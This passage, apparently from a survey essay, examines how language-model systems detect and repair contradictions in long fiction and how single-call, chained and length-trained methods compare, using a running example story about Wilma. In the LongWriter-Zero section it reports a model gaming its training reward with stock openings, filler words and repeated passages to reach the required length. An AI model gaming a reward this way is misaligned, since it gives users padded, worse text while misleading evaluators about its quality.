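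Some contradictions appear only when three or more details are compared. For example, the only road into town is under water all Friday, Wilma sleeps at the orchard on Thursday night, and she is at the council in town at eleven the next morning. Any two of these details are compatible, but all three together are not. The 200 details form about 1.3 million groups of three.

False alarms do harm because every edit can damage the story. Let $a$ be the share of reports that are correct, $b$ the chance that an edit fixes a real contradiction, and $h$ the chance that an edit creates a new one. If an editor acts on every report, the average number of contradictions removed per report is

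$$ab-h$$

If $b=0.9$ and $h=0.1$, acting on a report removes an average of 0.69 contradictions when the checker is right 88% of the time, about the rate Li and colleagues measured on planted errors. With the pair checker, which is right 20% of the time, it removes only 0.08. If $h$ were 0.2, acting on the pair checker's reports would add more contradictions than it removed.

### Re3's edit step

In 2022, Yang and colleagues tried to avoid so many false alarms by checking only facts about characters. For each character, Re3 recorded attributes and their values, such as "occupation: surveyor" or "hearing: deaf in left ear".

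After the system chose a draft of a passage, GPT-3 listed the facts about each character that the passage implied. A smaller version of GPT-3 turned these facts into attributes and values. Where the model tended to invent things, the system requested three outputs and kept only details that another of the three repeated or implied. A separate model then compared each new value with the old value of the same attribute. If they conflicted, the system sent the new passage to an editing version of GPT-3, with an instruction based on the recorded fact.

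This method needs far fewer comparisons. If each new detail about Wilma is compared with at most one old value, nine new sections with twenty details each require at most 180 comparisons.

To test the detector, the researchers had GPT-3 generate new versions of a character's description until one contradicted the original. They collected 50 pairs and generated a story from each description. Matching each story with both descriptions in its pair gave 100 consistent and 100 contradictory combinations. They scored the detector by its ROC-AUC, the chance that it gives a random contradictory combination a higher score than a random consistent one. Guessing would score 0.5. Re3's detector scored 0.684, while a simpler method that compared every sentence of the description with every sentence of the story scored 0.528.

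In the full system, editing made no measurable difference to readers' judgments:

| Share of stories judged | Without editing | Full Re3 |
|---|---|---|
| Interesting | 55.0% | 57.0% |
| Coherent in plot | 60.3% | 57.3% |
| Relevant to the premise | 59.3% | 59.3% |

None of these differences was statistically significant, so the lower coherence score doesn't show that editing did harm. The measures were also broad, so a reader could call a plot coherent even if a character's age changed halfway through.

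Yang and colleagues give several reasons for the result. Many contradictions concerned the setting or the current scene, which the detector didn't check. The detector also raised false alarms when an attribute changed for a good reason, as Wilma's job would if she resigned. The editing model could usually fix an isolated detail but was less reliable with larger changes, and it sometimes made unrequested ones. After the editing step, Shannon's story still described Jaxon as her friend's boyfriend.

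### Finding plot holes

Later models are better at finding such errors, but they also have trouble telling real faults from apparent ones. *Finding Flawed Fictions* (Sclar, Tsvetkov and Ahuja, 2025) introduced a test built from published short stories, mostly fairy tales, myths and legends. A language model picked a fact from the first act of each story and rewrote the whole story as if that fact were false. The researchers then joined the original first act to the rewritten second and third acts, and people checked that the result contained a real contradiction.

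The main test had 207 of these stories and 207 unaltered ones, with an average length of 731 words. A second test used 200 stories of 1,200 to 4,000 words. Models had to decide whether each story contained an error and, if so, identify sentences on both sides of the contradiction. In the table, "located" also counts unaltered stories that the model correctly left alone:

| Judge | Short: right about whether an error exists | Short: located | Longer: right about whether an error exists | Longer: located |
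|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 76% | 67% | 56% | 35% |
| The same, with a second check | 74% | 68% | 60% | 50% |
| o1, medium effort | 70% | 65% | 61% | 53% |
| Always answering "no error" | 50% | 50% | 51% | 51% |
| English undergraduates | 76% | 68% | not tested | not tested |

On the short stories, the best models matched the students. On the longer stories, which averaged only 2,703 words, the best model barely beat a judge that always answered "no error". More reasoning didn't reliably help. When o3-mini's reasoning grew from under 1,000 tokens to over 5,000, its location score on the short stories fell from 52% to 47%.

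These models are now old. The newer judge that Wan and Chen used caught nearly all the contradictions planted in much longer stories, but those contradictions were easy to spot. Finding the plot holes in this test often requires inferring what follows from a fact.

The false alarms matter especially for editing. Models flagged characters who were bluffing or only pretending to be nice, miscounted the characters still alive, and treated magic in fairy tales as a logical error. The students rarely made such mistakes, but they overlooked more details. In Wilma's story, a checker could report Rusk's lie about the henhouse step as a contradiction, and an automatic editor could then wrongly correct it by changing the story so that the step has just been mended.

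### Deciding which passage should give way

Even a correct report of a contradiction doesn't determine which passage to change. Re3 and ConWriter always edit the new one, and ConWriter does so before accepting the draft into the story. This is usually sensible, because later sections may already depend on the older fact. For example, Wilma's deaf ear is in the premise and perhaps in four or five scenes, while the whisper is in one.

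But sometimes it is better to change the older passage. In the horror story that Wan and Chen examined, the bishop is Armitage in the opening chapter and Haldane from chapter 4 on. An editor who notices this in chapter 4 can change the name back to Armitage, but at the end of the story it is easier to change the opening. Planting the photograph in the hallway also requires changing older text, which an editor limited to the newest passage could not do.

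Counting the affected passages doesn't settle every case. Cutting the uncle's claim that Wilma's father sold the strip would mean editing only one sentence, but it might also remove the best idea in the story. The choice depends on what the story is supposed to become, which someone has to decide or write into the outline.

### Changing a passage without new damage

The whisper in the van is harder to fix than the Monday visit. Wilma is driving in a country where people drive on the left, so her uncle sits on her left, beside her bad ear. Putting him behind the wheel would place him beside her good ear, but he has a flask between his knees, so the edit would make him a drunk driver. A safer edit would have Wilma stop at a level crossing and turn to face him before he speaks, but the line about the wipers drowning him out would then have to go.

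Bigger rewrites create more opportunities for such side effects. Sclar and colleagues asked models to retell classic fairy tales in modern settings. Their best detector flagged errors in 14% of the originals and in 27% to 53% of the retellings, depending on the model. In a separate summarising task, one model left out the scene in which a dragon's brothers wake him from a year-long sleep, so the dragon, who should still have been asleep, chased the prince. An edit that shortens a scene can also remove a necessary step.

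More recent models preserve facts well when they rewrite a single chapter. *StoryLens* (Cui, Mei and colleagues, 2026) had models adapt 867 chapters from 29 novels to different readers' tastes. A specially trained model and five leading general models produced rewrites in which 97.5% to 99.0% of the claims agreed with the original chapter and its context or reasonably added to them. At 99%, a chapter with 100 claims would still contain one contradiction. GPT-4o-mini judged the claims, however, so some of the contradictions may be false alarms.

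The experiment didn't involve repairing a contradiction, and the models received context only from the chapters before the one they rewrote. An editor changing section 2 of a ten-section story also has to check the eight sections after it.

Recording which passages depend on which facts can limit the damage. *StoryState* (2026) does this for picture books. If a user decides that the heroine should have green eyes throughout, the system changes the character record and redoes only the affected pages. An agent then compares the new pages with the record and, where necessary, with neighbouring pages. In a novel the dependencies are harder to list, since a character can act on a fact without anyone mentioning it.

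### Can a model correct its own writing?

Models that reason before they answer could in principle find and fix faults before anyone sees the text. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *R2-Write* that these models seldom do so when writing. Their reasoning on writing tasks was mostly planning, whereas in mathematics they often checked their answers or went back to try another approach. The reasoning version of Qwen3-30B scored only slightly higher than the non-reasoning version on a writing benchmark (79.1 against 78.2 out of 100), but much higher on a mathematics competition (73.9 against 24.6).

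The researchers then trained smaller models on examples in which a writer improved a draft in response to a judge's comments. Later training rewarded a reflection only if it identified a real problem, suggested a suitable change, and led to that change in the final text. This training raised an 8-billion-parameter model's score on the writing benchmark from 71.8 to 83.8. Without the reward for useful reflections, the model reached 82.2. Language models did the scoring, and the benchmark covers general writing rather than long stories. The result therefore shows that models can learn to revise, but not that they can keep a novel consistent.

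Wu, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *SuperWriter*, also trained a small model to plan, write and revise. A checker reviews each paragraph of the finished draft for logical errors, unclear wording and departures from the plan, and an editor then makes targeted changes. The trained model scored 8.51 out of 10 on a writing benchmark, compared with 7.43 for a standard model of the same size. It scored 8.2 on literature and art, below its average. The gains come from planning, revision and further training together, so they don't show how much revision contributed. Most of the benchmark also isn't fiction.

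Evidence from other tasks suggests that simply asking a model to "check your work" may not be enough. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of research on AI agents that carry out long tasks, reports that self-correction doesn't reliably improve reasoning without some outside source of information. Fiction has no answer key, but the premise, the outline and the earlier sections can partly serve as one. Asking "Does this scene agree that Wilma is deaf in her left ear?" gives the model something definite to compare, while asking "Is this scene good?" leaves it with the same preferences that produced the scene.

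### After each section or after the whole draft

Editing after each section keeps an error from spreading. If someone corrects "Monday" before section 8 exists, the change affects one sentence. If the correction waits until the draft is finished, the last three sections may all take place the following week and need rewriting.

*ConWriter* tests this kind of early repair on stories. If the system can't repair a scene within a limited number of attempts, it rejects the scene. With a target of 12,000 words, the density of contradictions was lower than for stories written in a single response:

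| Model | Single response | ConWriter | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 0.330 | 0.163 | 51% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.660 | 0.326 | 51% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 0.079 | 0.032 | 59% |

For the first two models, the reductions at 3,000 words were 79% and 87%, so the benefit shrank as the stories grew. With only 20 stories per model, DeepSeek's scores correspond to about 16 contradictions in total without the system and 8 with it. The tests also don't separate the effect of repair from the effects of the system's other parts. Removing the structured checks raised DeepSeek's contradiction density from 0.13 to 0.68 at the 3,000-word target, but it also made the stories about twice as long.

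An editor revising the finished draft can find problems that an earlier check can't, such as that nobody ever explained the cement or that section 9 needs a photograph in section 2. A final pass also requires less reading. Rereading the whole story after every section means reading 55 sections for a ten-section story and 820 for a forty-section one, while a single final pass covers 10 or 40. Editors who check as the story is written can reduce this reading by comparing each new section with a short record, provided that the record is correct.

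The two kinds of editing can be combined. Names, dates and physical facts are easy to check as the story grows, but clues, pacing and loose threads often can't be checked until the ending is written. SuperWriter revises after drafting and ConWriter revises before accepting each scene, but the systems differ in too many other ways for their results to show which timing works better.

### Local fixes and structural rewriting

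Many faults can't be fixed by correcting individual sentences. If Wilma drives to the coast in section 4 and the next five sections are about her uncle, the story has drifted from the boundary case. To bring it back, someone has to cut the trip, shorten it, or make the uncle's story provide the missing proof.

Some revision systems rule out such changes on purpose. *CraftAlign* (2026), which aims to make AI stories read more like human ones, prompts the model to keep the main plot, scene order and ending, and to stay within 85% to 115% of the original length. The model may change sentences, dialogue and sensory detail. An editor following these rules could improve the van scene but would have to leave Wilma at the coast.

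*Plug-and-Play Dramaturge* (2025) attempts larger revisions of finished scripts. It reads the whole script first, then examines it in detail, and only then revises. The order matters because an editor who starts with individual scenes may polish dialogue in a scene that should be cut. The paper also warns that changes in several places can introduce new contradictions.

Structural changes are easier to make in a plan than in prose, and PLOTTER, by Gu and colleagues, makes them in its plot graph before the script is written. Its critics examine theme first, then characters, then plot, so that the plot repairs take the earlier changes into account. A writer with a finished draft could do something similar by outlining what the sections actually contain, repairing that outline, and rewriting only the sections that no longer fit.

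### What a person adds between sections

A human editor can decide the story's purpose, including whether to build a new ending around the uncle's revelation. The editor can also recognise that Rusk's lie about the henhouse is deliberate, or that a third evening with the map is one too many.

Some people who write fiction with language models describe editing this way in online discussions. One says the most satisfying results came from generating a couple of hundred tokens at a time and editing along the way, using the model as a writing aid rather than a co-author. Another says the human has to supply the variety because the model's ideas are predictable. These are personal reports, so they don't show how the same stories would have turned out without the editing.

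*TreeWriter* (2026) presents an editor that arranges a long document as a tree, with an AI agent that can load relevant parts and suggest changes. In a study, 12 people used it for both long-document editing and creative writing. It did better than Google Docs with Gemini on how well they could explore ideas, how helpful the AI was and how much control they felt over the text. Eight people then used it for two months, and the tree structure helped them write together. The study doesn't show whether their documents had fewer contradictions.

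People also miss a lot when they read quickly, as the two professional writers did in the ConStory-Bench test. A model can list possible conflicts and quote both passages for each, and a person can then discard the false alarms and choose what to change. For the van scene, the list would include the Monday visit and the whisper. It would probably also include the uncle's claim about the sale, which the writer might decide to keep.

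## Whether one long call, or a model trained for length, avoids the drift

Chained continuation stops after each section, which allows editing between sections. A current model can also write all 10,000 words of Wilma's story in a single response. That should avoid the drift if the stops cause it, but it won't if the cause is length.

Stopping between sections has no effect by itself. If a program stops the model every 1,300 tokens and restarts it from exactly the same text, the model computes the same probabilities as if it had never stopped, because each token depends only on the text before it. An error in section 3 is in the context for section 4 whether the story is written in one call or several, and the single-call stories in ConStory-Bench also contained contradictions.

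### What a new request changes

Real requests also add text to the context and sometimes remove it. With $I$ for the instruction and $r$ for any reasoning the model writes before it answers, a single call samples section $t$ from

$$p(s_t\mid P,I,r,s_1,\dots,s_{t-1})$$

With the full text in the prompt, chained continuation samples it from

$$p(s_t\mid P,I_1,s_1,\dots,I_{t-1},s_{t-1},I_t,r_t)$$

The single instruction $I$ covers the whole story, so it can include the total length and a request for an ending. "Write the next section" includes neither, so at section 7 the model has no information about whether three sections remain or thirty.

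Each request also produces a finished response, so a story written in ten requests has ten places where the model might write a closing passage about Wilma and her map.

If the model plans a story and then writes it in one call, the plan stays in the context until the last sentence. In chained continuation, the model reasons again for each section, and some products discard the earlier reasoning.

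Many chained systems also replace the earlier sections with a summary, so the model writes the next section without seeing the earlier prose. Keeping the full text and adding an outline that gives the number of sections would remove most of these differences.

### One call against three chained systems

Wan and Chen's tests at 10,000 words included single calls. They also included StoryWriter, in which several agents plan a story as events and sub-events, write them and compress the earlier text into a short history. The CEDs count every reported contradiction, and the costs are for DeepSeek:

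| Method | CED, DeepSeek-V4-Flash | CED, GPT-5.6 Luna | Quality out of 10, DeepSeek / Luna | Cost per story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single call | 9.29 | 7.96 | 8.7 / 9.2 | $0.02 |
| Outline and rolling summary | 9.17 | 6.65 | 8.9 / 9.2 | $0.19 |
| StoryWriter | 11.80 | 7.68 | 7.4 / 8.4 | $0.07 |
| DOME | 16.77 | 11.42 | 4.9 / 7.0 | $0.76 |

Compared with a single call, the outline and rolling summary reduced contradictions by about 1% with DeepSeek, which is too little to mean anything, and by 16% with GPT-5.6 Luna. Splitting the story into requests therefore didn't make it less consistent overall, at least when each request included an outline. But Wan and Chen didn't test a chain of requests without an outline or plan, so the outline may have offset some harm from the splitting.

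The more elaborate systems often did worse than a single call. DOME's density of contradictions was 80% higher than the single call's with DeepSeek and 43% higher with GPT-5.6 Luna, although DOME ran on only 20 prompts. StoryWriter's was 27% higher with DeepSeek and 4% lower with GPT-5.6 Luna. Splitting a plot into events, compressing the history and retrieving facts can all lose information, and these steps may be unnecessary when the model still has the whole story in its context.

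Style was more stable in stories written in a single call. With GPT-5.6 Luna, the judge found 0.02 style shifts per 10,000 words in the single-call stories, 0.17 with the rolling summary, 0.49 with StoryWriter and 0.75 with DOME. The order was the same with DeepSeek. This is probably because none of the chained systems kept all the earlier prose in the prompt, so the model had less of the narrator's voice to match.

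The outline and summary reduced some factual inconsistencies. With GPT-5.6 Luna, mismatched quantities fell from 1.55 to 0.99 and contradictory durations from 0.89 to 0.53. But with both models, abandoned threads were slightly more common than in the single-call stories.

An older experiment kept the full text in the prompt. Bai, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *LongWriter*, had GPT-4o plan a text as a list of paragraphs, each with a word count, and then write them one at a time. They also tried writing the paragraphs in parallel, so that none of the requests included the earlier text. About a quarter of the 120 writing tasks were literary or creative. GPT-4o scored the quality out of 100:

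| Method | 2,000 to 4,000 words requested | 4,000 to 20,000 words requested |
|---|---|---|
| Single call | 93.0 | 85.3 |
| One paragraph at a time, with the earlier text | 90.2 | 87.5 |
| Paragraphs in parallel, without the earlier text | 85.6 | 80.9 |

Writing one paragraph at a time lowered the score for the shorter texts by about three points. Bai and colleagues noticed that these texts sometimes restated earlier paragraphs and often stopped to summarise, which is what we would expect if the model treats each response as a complete piece. This method scored higher at the longer lengths, but that comparison is less useful because the single responses were far too short.

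Leaving out the earlier text did more damage than splitting up the writing. This suggests that the prompt's contents matter more than the number of requests. The evidence is limited because GPT-4o is an old model and was judging its own work. A cleaner test, which none of these studies included, would have a current model write the same stories in one call and in ten, at the same length, with the full text so far in every prompt and no outline.

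### When the instructions arrive in pieces

The evidence is much stronger that models do worse when a task arrives over several turns. For *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025), Laban, Hayashi and colleagues took 600 instructions from existing benchmarks and split each into pieces. One instruction was to work out how long Jay needs to make 60 snowballs if he makes 20 an hour and two melt every 15 minutes. In the split version, the first message contains only the question of how long it will be before Jay is ready for the snowball fight, and the numbers follow in later messages.

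A language model played the user and revealed at most one piece of the instruction per turn. The 15 tested models had to write code, database queries, commands for other software, captions for tables, summaries and answers to arithmetic problems. They scored 39% lower on average than when they received the original instruction. When they received all the pieces at once as a list, they kept 95.1% of their original performance, so the rewording explains little of the loss.

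Most of the loss was in reliability. Laban and colleagues ran each task ten times per model. The 90th-percentile score, which represents a good run, fell by 16%, while the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles more than doubled. The models often answered before they had all the information, filled in the rest with assumptions and then relied too heavily on those early answers. Thinking models had resisted self-conditioning in the running-sum experiment, but here the thinking models o3 and DeepSeek-R1 lost about as much as the other models.

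Repeating the instructions recovered part of the loss. These are GPT-4o's average scores on four of the tasks:

| How the instruction arrived | Score |
|---|---|
| Whole | 93.0 |
| In pieces, all in one message | 90.9 |
| One piece per turn | 59.1 |
| One piece per turn, with all earlier pieces repeated each time | 65.3 |
| One piece per turn, with everything restated at the end | 76.6 |

This finding applies only partly to chained fiction, because the first request for a story usually contains the whole premise. In Laban and colleagues' translation test, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini did no worse when they received a document two sentences at a time than when they received it all at once. The models could translate each sentence without waiting for the rest. Writing the next section of a story is similar because the existing text can stay as it is, but the sections depend on one another far more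 than those sentences did. The researchers didn't test creative writing.

The result applies more directly to a writer who invents requirements along the way. Suppose the writer first mentions in the request for section 5 that Wilma's uncle moved the boundary stone. By then, the model may have built a case against Rusk over four sections. Laban and colleagues advise users to gather all their requirements into one instruction and start a new conversation. For a story, that means updating the premise and changing the sections that no longer fit it.

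### Reaching the requested length

A single call has to produce the whole story at the right length. Wan and Chen asked for 10,000 words and accepted stories within 20% of that. Only 21% of DeepSeek-V4-Flash's first attempts met this standard, compared with 74% of GPT-5.6 Luna's. An accepted story took 1.9 calls on average with DeepSeek-V4-Flash and 1.3 with GPT-5.6 Luna.

When a single call fails, the whole story has to be redone, whereas a system that writes by chapter only has to redo the chapter. The single call was still by far the cheapest method at this length. Wan and Chen didn't try it for longer stories because it couldn't reach those lengths reliably. A 100,000-word novel would also slightly exceed the output limit of Anthropic's recent models.

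In 2024, models stopped much sooner. Bai and colleagues asked eight of them for texts of up to 30,000 words, such as a history of the Roman Empire, and found an output limit of roughly 2,000 words. They suspected that the models had seen too few long examples during fine-tuning. To test this, they trained versions of a 9-billion-parameter model on examples of at most 500, 1,000 and 2,000 words. The longest texts these versions wrote were about 600, 900 and 1,800 words.

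The researchers then used the paragraph-by-paragraph method to have GPT-4o write 6,000 examples of 2,000 to 32,000 words. Two small models trained on these examples could then write 10,000 to 20,000 words in a single response. Because the examples came from a chained system, the models may have learned its repetitions too.

This work tested length thoroughly but global structure only loosely. GPT-4o scored the texts for coherence. The researchers also showed that other language models predicted the later parts of the texts more accurately than the earlier parts. This suggests that the parts are connected, but a text that repeats itself would also become easier to predict. Neither test checked for contradictions or abandoned threads.

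### Rewarding long texts

Wu, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *LongWriter-Zero*, replaced imitation with reinforcement learning. They first continued training a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on 30 billion tokens, mostly from books. The model then wrote several responses to each of many requests from real users, and the training reinforced the responses that scored better than the others. The score combined length, writing quality and format, with a penalty for repetition.

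For a response of $\ell$ words, a target range from $a$ to $b$, and a maximum length $m$, the length score was

$$r_{\text{length}}=\begin{cases}\ell/a & \text{if }\ell<a\\ 1 & \text{if }a\le\ell\le b\\ (m-\ell)/(m-b) & \text{if }\ell>b\end{cases}$$

For a request of 10,000 words, the target range is 9,000 to 11,000. A 4,500-word story about Wilma would score 0.5 for length, and a 10,000-word story would score 1 even if she heard the whisper in her left ear. A separate reward model scored the writing quality and might have lowered the story's score for the whisper, but the training included no specific check for contradictions.

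LongWriter-Zero scored 8.69 out of 10 on a general writing benchmark, about the same as the much larger Qwen3-235B, which scored 8.68. Its lowest subject score was 8.4, for literature and art. Training the model to think before writing raised its chess-style rating in direct comparisons with other models from 668 to 1,221. Bai and colleagues had earlier trained a model by imitation to write an outline first, and it made little difference, so it may matter that LongWriter-Zero's reward favored plans that led to better texts. But only 40% of the 100 requests in these comparisons asked for more than 2,000 words.

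The model also learned habits that raised its score without improving its writing. According to Wu and colleagues, it used stock openings such as "Early morning...", added impressive words that contributed nothing, and repeated passages with small changes to reach the required length. In Wilma's story, a model could easily add words this way by writing a fourth evening with the map. Extra checks reduced these habits but didn't eliminate them.

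Wu and colleagues didn't test plot consistency separately, and one of their printed examples has a problem with it. The request was for a 400-word ghost story with "clear logic". In the first paragraph, the narrator remembers a childhood in a rocking chair, with "my mom's hands on my shoulders". In the second, the mother died giving birth to the narrator. The two passages conflict unless the hands were her ghost's. The model's reasoning had included both the death in childbirth and a reminder to check for logical inconsistencies.

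In ConStory-Bench, Li and colleagues later measured a CED of 0.669 for LongWriter-Zero, somewhat worse than the 0.537 of Qwen3-32B, a newer model of the same size without this training. LongWriter-Zero's stories averaged 13,393 words, well over the length requested. The training had clearly enabled the model to write long stories, but it hadn't made the model unusually consistent.

### Training on the plans of finished novels

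A third approach teaches the model to plan a book before writing it. *Towards Human-Level Book-Writing Capability*, by Pageshift Entertainment, started with about 6,000 public-domain books. Language models summarised each book's scenes, then its chapters, then the whole book, and wrote a request that the book could have answered. The researchers then trained a 14-billion-parameter model in the reverse order. Given the request, it learned to predict the summaries, which served as plans, and then the original book, token by token. The plans made up 39% of the training text.

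This could address Bachmann and Nagarajan's worry that ordinary training hides an author's planning. When the model learns to predict chapter 2 of a novel, its context already includes a plan derived from the finished book. If the plan ends with a photograph settling a boundary dispute, the model can learn to connect that ending with a photograph on the wall in chapter 2. In an ordinary copy of the novel, the ending comes after chapter 2, so the model can't use it to predict that chapter.

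The tests of writing quality covered only first chapters. They used 360 requests and seven criteria from narrative theory. Language models extracted information from each chapter, and fixed rules determined whether it met each criterion. The trained model beat GPT-5.5 on all seven criteria and Claude Opus 4.8 on four. It left an important mystery open at the end of 32.2% of chapters, compared with less than 8% for the other two models. This suggests that the training weakened the tendency to resolve everything too early. Claude did better than the trained model at keeping a character's goal active throughout the chapter, which is more closely related to drift.

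The researchers did test whether later chapters followed their plans. A judge scored each chapter from 1 to 7, and the researchers rescaled the scores to run from 0% to 100%. The average was 73.1% for the first chapter but fell as low as 37.2% for one later chapter. They concluded that the model didn't follow its plans well enough for reliable book-length writing. The test didn't measure contradictions between chapters or whether later chapters resolved clues planted earlier.

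Some of the story is lost before the model writes any prose. For original fiction, the model's short preview matched the request well (93.7%), but the more detailed book plan matched the preview much less closely (54.2%). If Wilma's photograph is in the preview but not in the plan, a chapter can leave the photograph out and still follow the plan perfectly.
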